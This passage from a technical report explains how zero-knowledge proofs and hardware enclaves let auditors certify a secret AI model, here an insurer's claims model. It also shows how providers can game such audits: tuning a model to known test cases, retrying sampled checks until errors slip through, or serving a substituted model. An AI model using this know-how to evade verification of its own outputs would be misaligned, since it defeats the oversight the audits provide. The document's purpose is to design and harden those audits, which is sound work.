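3. The insurer runs the model on the claims and proves that the committed model gets at least 95% of them right. The auditor learns that the model passed, but not its weights.
4. The auditor certifies the commitment, for example by signing it.
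5. For each later claim, the insurer sends the customer the decision and a proof that the certified model produced it from that claim.

The oblivious audit described earlier uses private information retrieval to hide which answers the auditor chooses. It does not show which model produced those answers, but step 5 does.

### How a proof can be cheaper to check than to produce

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the insurer claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C. With n rows and n columns in each, the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. The auditor can instead pick a random column of numbers r and check whether:

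A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes 3n² multiplications, about 1,400 times fewer when n is 4,096. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. If each number in r can take two billion values, a wrong C passes at most one time in two billion.

Proof systems combine many random checks of this kind, and use commitments so that the checker never needs the matrices. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that works backwards from the model's output to its input. The random numbers come from hashing the prover's earlier messages, so the prover cannot simply choose convenient numbers, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

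These checks need exact arithmetic, but ordinary models round their numbers, and the rounding varies between processors. Most systems therefore convert the model into a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two related models, the converted versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a set of exam questions, so many of the differences probably do little harm. But the proof covers only the converted model, so an insurer that certified that version and used the original would be using a slightly different model from the one that passed.

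### What researchers have proved so far

In ZKAudit, a protocol that Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues presented in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the provider commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. The provider can then answer an auditor's question about either, such as whether the dataset contains a particular copyrighted work, and prove that its answer is correct. The designers demonstrated the protocol on image classifiers and simple recommender systems.

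Proofs of training still take a lot of computing time for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a sample of 512 tokens, with models of 125 million to 13 billion weights. At 130.6 seconds per sample, proving every token of a 4.6-trillion-token corpus like OLMo 2's would take about 37,000 years on the same equipment. An auditor could at best check a few samples of such a training run.

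Proofs of individual answers have advanced much faster. The table combines measurements from Solberg with figures that *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives for three earlier systems. The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2 | 81 million | 3,652 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 81 million or more | 21.8 seconds |
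| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

The largest model with a published proving speed appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that has about 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. In November 2026 Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, which proves that an answer came from this model without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could expose a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

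*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's performance. Committing to the model's weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The prover then handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre GPU. A 1,024-token request produces an 18.8-megabyte proof, which takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

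According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the answer by default. That is enough for a claims model that replies "approve" or "deny" in a single token, but not for one that writes a letter explaining its decision. An optional setting covers every token, but to a looser standard. Sable covers whole replies, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the model, and a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

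#### The cost of proving a fairness result

Four of the nine certification schemes that Luck and colleagues review certify fairness. Three certify fairness between groups, which the demographic parity gap measures, and the fourth certifies fairness to individuals. Many insurers would not need a special scheme, however. If the auditor may see the model's decisions on the test claims, the insurer can prove each decision and the auditor can calculate the gap. If the decisions must stay secret, the insurer must include the calculation in the proof and show only that the gap is below the limit.

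An audit that can detect a 5-point gap needs about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 claims for two groups. If each claim takes 1,024 tokens, FlashProve's published speed implies about eight hours on one GPU and 59 gigabytes of proofs. With Sable, at 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, the same number of claims would cost about $200. A single audit is therefore affordable even for a fairly large model.

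Proving every later decision is much more expensive, multiplying the insurer's computing costs by 70 or more. Song proposes proving about 1% of responses, after the provider has committed to all of them. This would roughly double the cost of running the model. If the insurer used another model for 300 decisions and could not predict which ones it would have to prove, the checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

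Another way to reduce the work of proving is to prove only part of each computation. Song's system checks randomly chosen blocks of the original model's arithmetic and allows for ordinary rounding, so the provider does not have to convert the model to whole numbers. If half of the computation were wrong, a check of ten random blocks would miss it about once in 1,000 attempts. A dishonest provider could keep retrying until the sample missed the errors, so the strictest version samples 315 blocks and tokens. Even then, the default settings accept a response if slightly less than half of its computation is wrong. Song argues that this still catches the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, because they affect most of the computation. The system has been slow so far, taking 450 seconds to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

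### The hardware route

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner should not be able to see or alter what happens inside. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. The signing key is built into the chip and should never leave it.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to bring together two parties that do not trust each other. For the insurer, the audit would work like this:

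1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the audit code and the test claims.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key and publishes an attestation that covers both.
3. The insurer and the auditor check the attestation. The insurer then encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the code and the claims.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the audit code on the model and outputs a single overall result.
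5. The enclave signs a statement that links hashes of the model, the code and the claims to this result, and publishes it in a public log.
6. Later, an enclave that serves customers loads the insurer's model and refuses to run it unless its hash matches the one in the log. Each customer gets a decision with an attestation that links it to the model and its audit result.

The researchers tested this design on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. They had to compress the model's weights to 4 bits each because the enclave had little memory.

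| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct exam answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it required a larger rented machine, which raised the cost by a factor of 2.2. Most of the overhead came from doing without a GPU. Compared with the GPU, the enclave cost 48 times as much per token. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 leaves out the enclave and compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.)

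These figures probably overstate the overhead of the hardware route today. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs that support enclaves to have an overhead of about five times. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which the protection reduced speed by 15.4% for single requests and by 2.9% for 64 requests at once. Those measurements cover running a model, not a complete audit, but they suggest that attesting every answer could be practical when proving every answer is not.

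#### What the parties have to trust

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip and its maker. In the prototype, Amazon supplied the enclave technology and ran the computers. Anyone who extracted the signing key could sign a false audit result. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves from other makers, including one that gives the processor false information about where its memory is. Attestations identify the software image and firmware, so users can reject versions with known faults, but undiscovered faults remain a risk. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and compare the results. This would make a false result harder to produce, but a leak in any one enclave would expose the model and the test claims.

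The design also allows a provider to audit a compressed copy and serve the full model, with an attestation that the copy came from the original. A compressed model can still behave differently from the full one, so the auditor would have to test how closely the two agree.

Users of zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematical assumptions and on the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow reference checker in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two checkers gave the same result on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, however, the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

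| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted execution environment |
|---|---|---|
| What users must trust | Cryptographic assumptions, checking software | Chip maker, firmware, software image |
| Does the provider see the test cases? | Yes, in most schemes | No |
| Measured overhead | 72 to 94 times normal GPU use (FlashProve) | 2.2 times the same processor, 48 times a GPU (Attestable Audits) |
| Largest model in these tests | 400 billion weights | 8 billion weights, compressed |

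### When a valid proof certifies a bad model

An accuracy proof covers one model and one list of test cases, but auditors want to know how the model treats people outside that list. If the provider knows the test cases before it commits to a model, it can prepare one that does well on those cases and badly on others, and the proof will still be correct.

In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model that a proof would have certified as over 99% accurate got less than 30% of new cases right, although the new cases came from the same population. In another of their experiments, models showed almost no parity gap on the audit set but a gap close to the maximum on new data. Common statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data did not reveal the problem. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are simple models, but early results suggest that neural networks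 are vulnerable too.

Six of the nine published schemes reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. Three of these six are vulnerable only under certain conditions. Their designers did not specify when the provider first sees the test data, but suggested using public datasets, which the provider would already know. The cryptography in all of these schemes is sound, so the remedy is a better audit procedure.

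#### Test data that the provider could not have known

The remedy is to choose the test data independently of the model and its training data. In Luck and colleagues' method, the insurer first commits to its model, the auditor then draws a fresh random sample of claims, and the insurer finally produces the proof. The insurer may know what kinds of claims to expect, but it cannot tailor the committed model to the particular claims in the sample.

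They also calculate how large the sample must be. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t, draws n claims, and passes the model if it gets at most a share t + δ of them wrong. A model whose true error rate is t or less should pass, and one whose true rate is above t + 2δ should fail. For either kind of model, the chance of the wrong verdict is at most:

2 × e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 claims and a δ of 2 percentage points, this chance is below 0.1%. If the insurer's model may get 5% of claims wrong, the auditor passes it at a measured error rate of up to 7%, and can then be confident that the true rate is at most 9%. Halving δ to 1 point requires 40,000 claims. The formula is cautious because it has to hold for any error rate. For rates between 5% and 9%, a calculation with the standard error shows that about 2,000 claims are enough for a δ of 2 points.

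This leaves most of the work to the auditor, who needs to know the right decision for every claim. If an expert takes 15 minutes over each one, 10,000 claims take 2,500 hours. At FlashProve's speed, the proofs would take about 26 hours on one GPU, so the expert's time would probably cost far more than the cryptography. A parity audit is cheaper because it needs only claims from people whose group the auditor knows, not the right decisions.

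The auditor also has to find claims that the insurer has not seen, but most realistic claims are in the insurer's own files. One solution is to use claims that customers file after the insurer has committed to a fixed model. The auditor would still need a complete list, perhaps with copies from the customers, because the insurer could otherwise leave out claims that its model handles badly.

An auditor can usually use fresh data for only one audit, because the insurer sees the claims when it produces the proof and could use them to prepare its next model. The auditor should also limit the number of attempts. If a bad model has a 0.1% chance of passing, an insurer that submits 100 different bad models has almost a 10% chance of passing with at least one.

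Enclaves have an advantage here, because the insurer never sees the test claims and learns only the overall result. The auditor could reuse a set of claims more safely, though the insurer would still learn a little about them from each new result. This protection works only if the claims are secret to begin with. The benchmarks in the prototype of Attestable Audits were public, so a provider could have prepared for them.

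### What no proof supplies

The auditor still has to choose the right property to prove. In the earlier example of biased hiring records, the model rejected a fifth of group B's qualified people but agreed with every record. An employer could produce a valid proof that this model was 100% accurate, measured against those records. Keeping the model secret also makes such mistakes harder to notice, because an auditor who learns only that the model passed cannot discover unexpected faults in its answers, weights or training data.

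A proof also covers only the model's output. The insurer's customers can check that the certified model approved their claims, but the insurer could still have a rule that sends every large claim to an employee who refuses it. The certificate would have to cover that rule too, or the auditor would have to examine what happened to the claims afterwards.

Finally, a certificate does not carry over to an updated model. Retraining changes the weights, so the insurer needs a new commitment, and the old audit does not establish the new model's accuracy. Commitments make the change visible, whereas an auditor who has only the model's answers must infer it statistically. The auditor then needs fresh test data for every new version.
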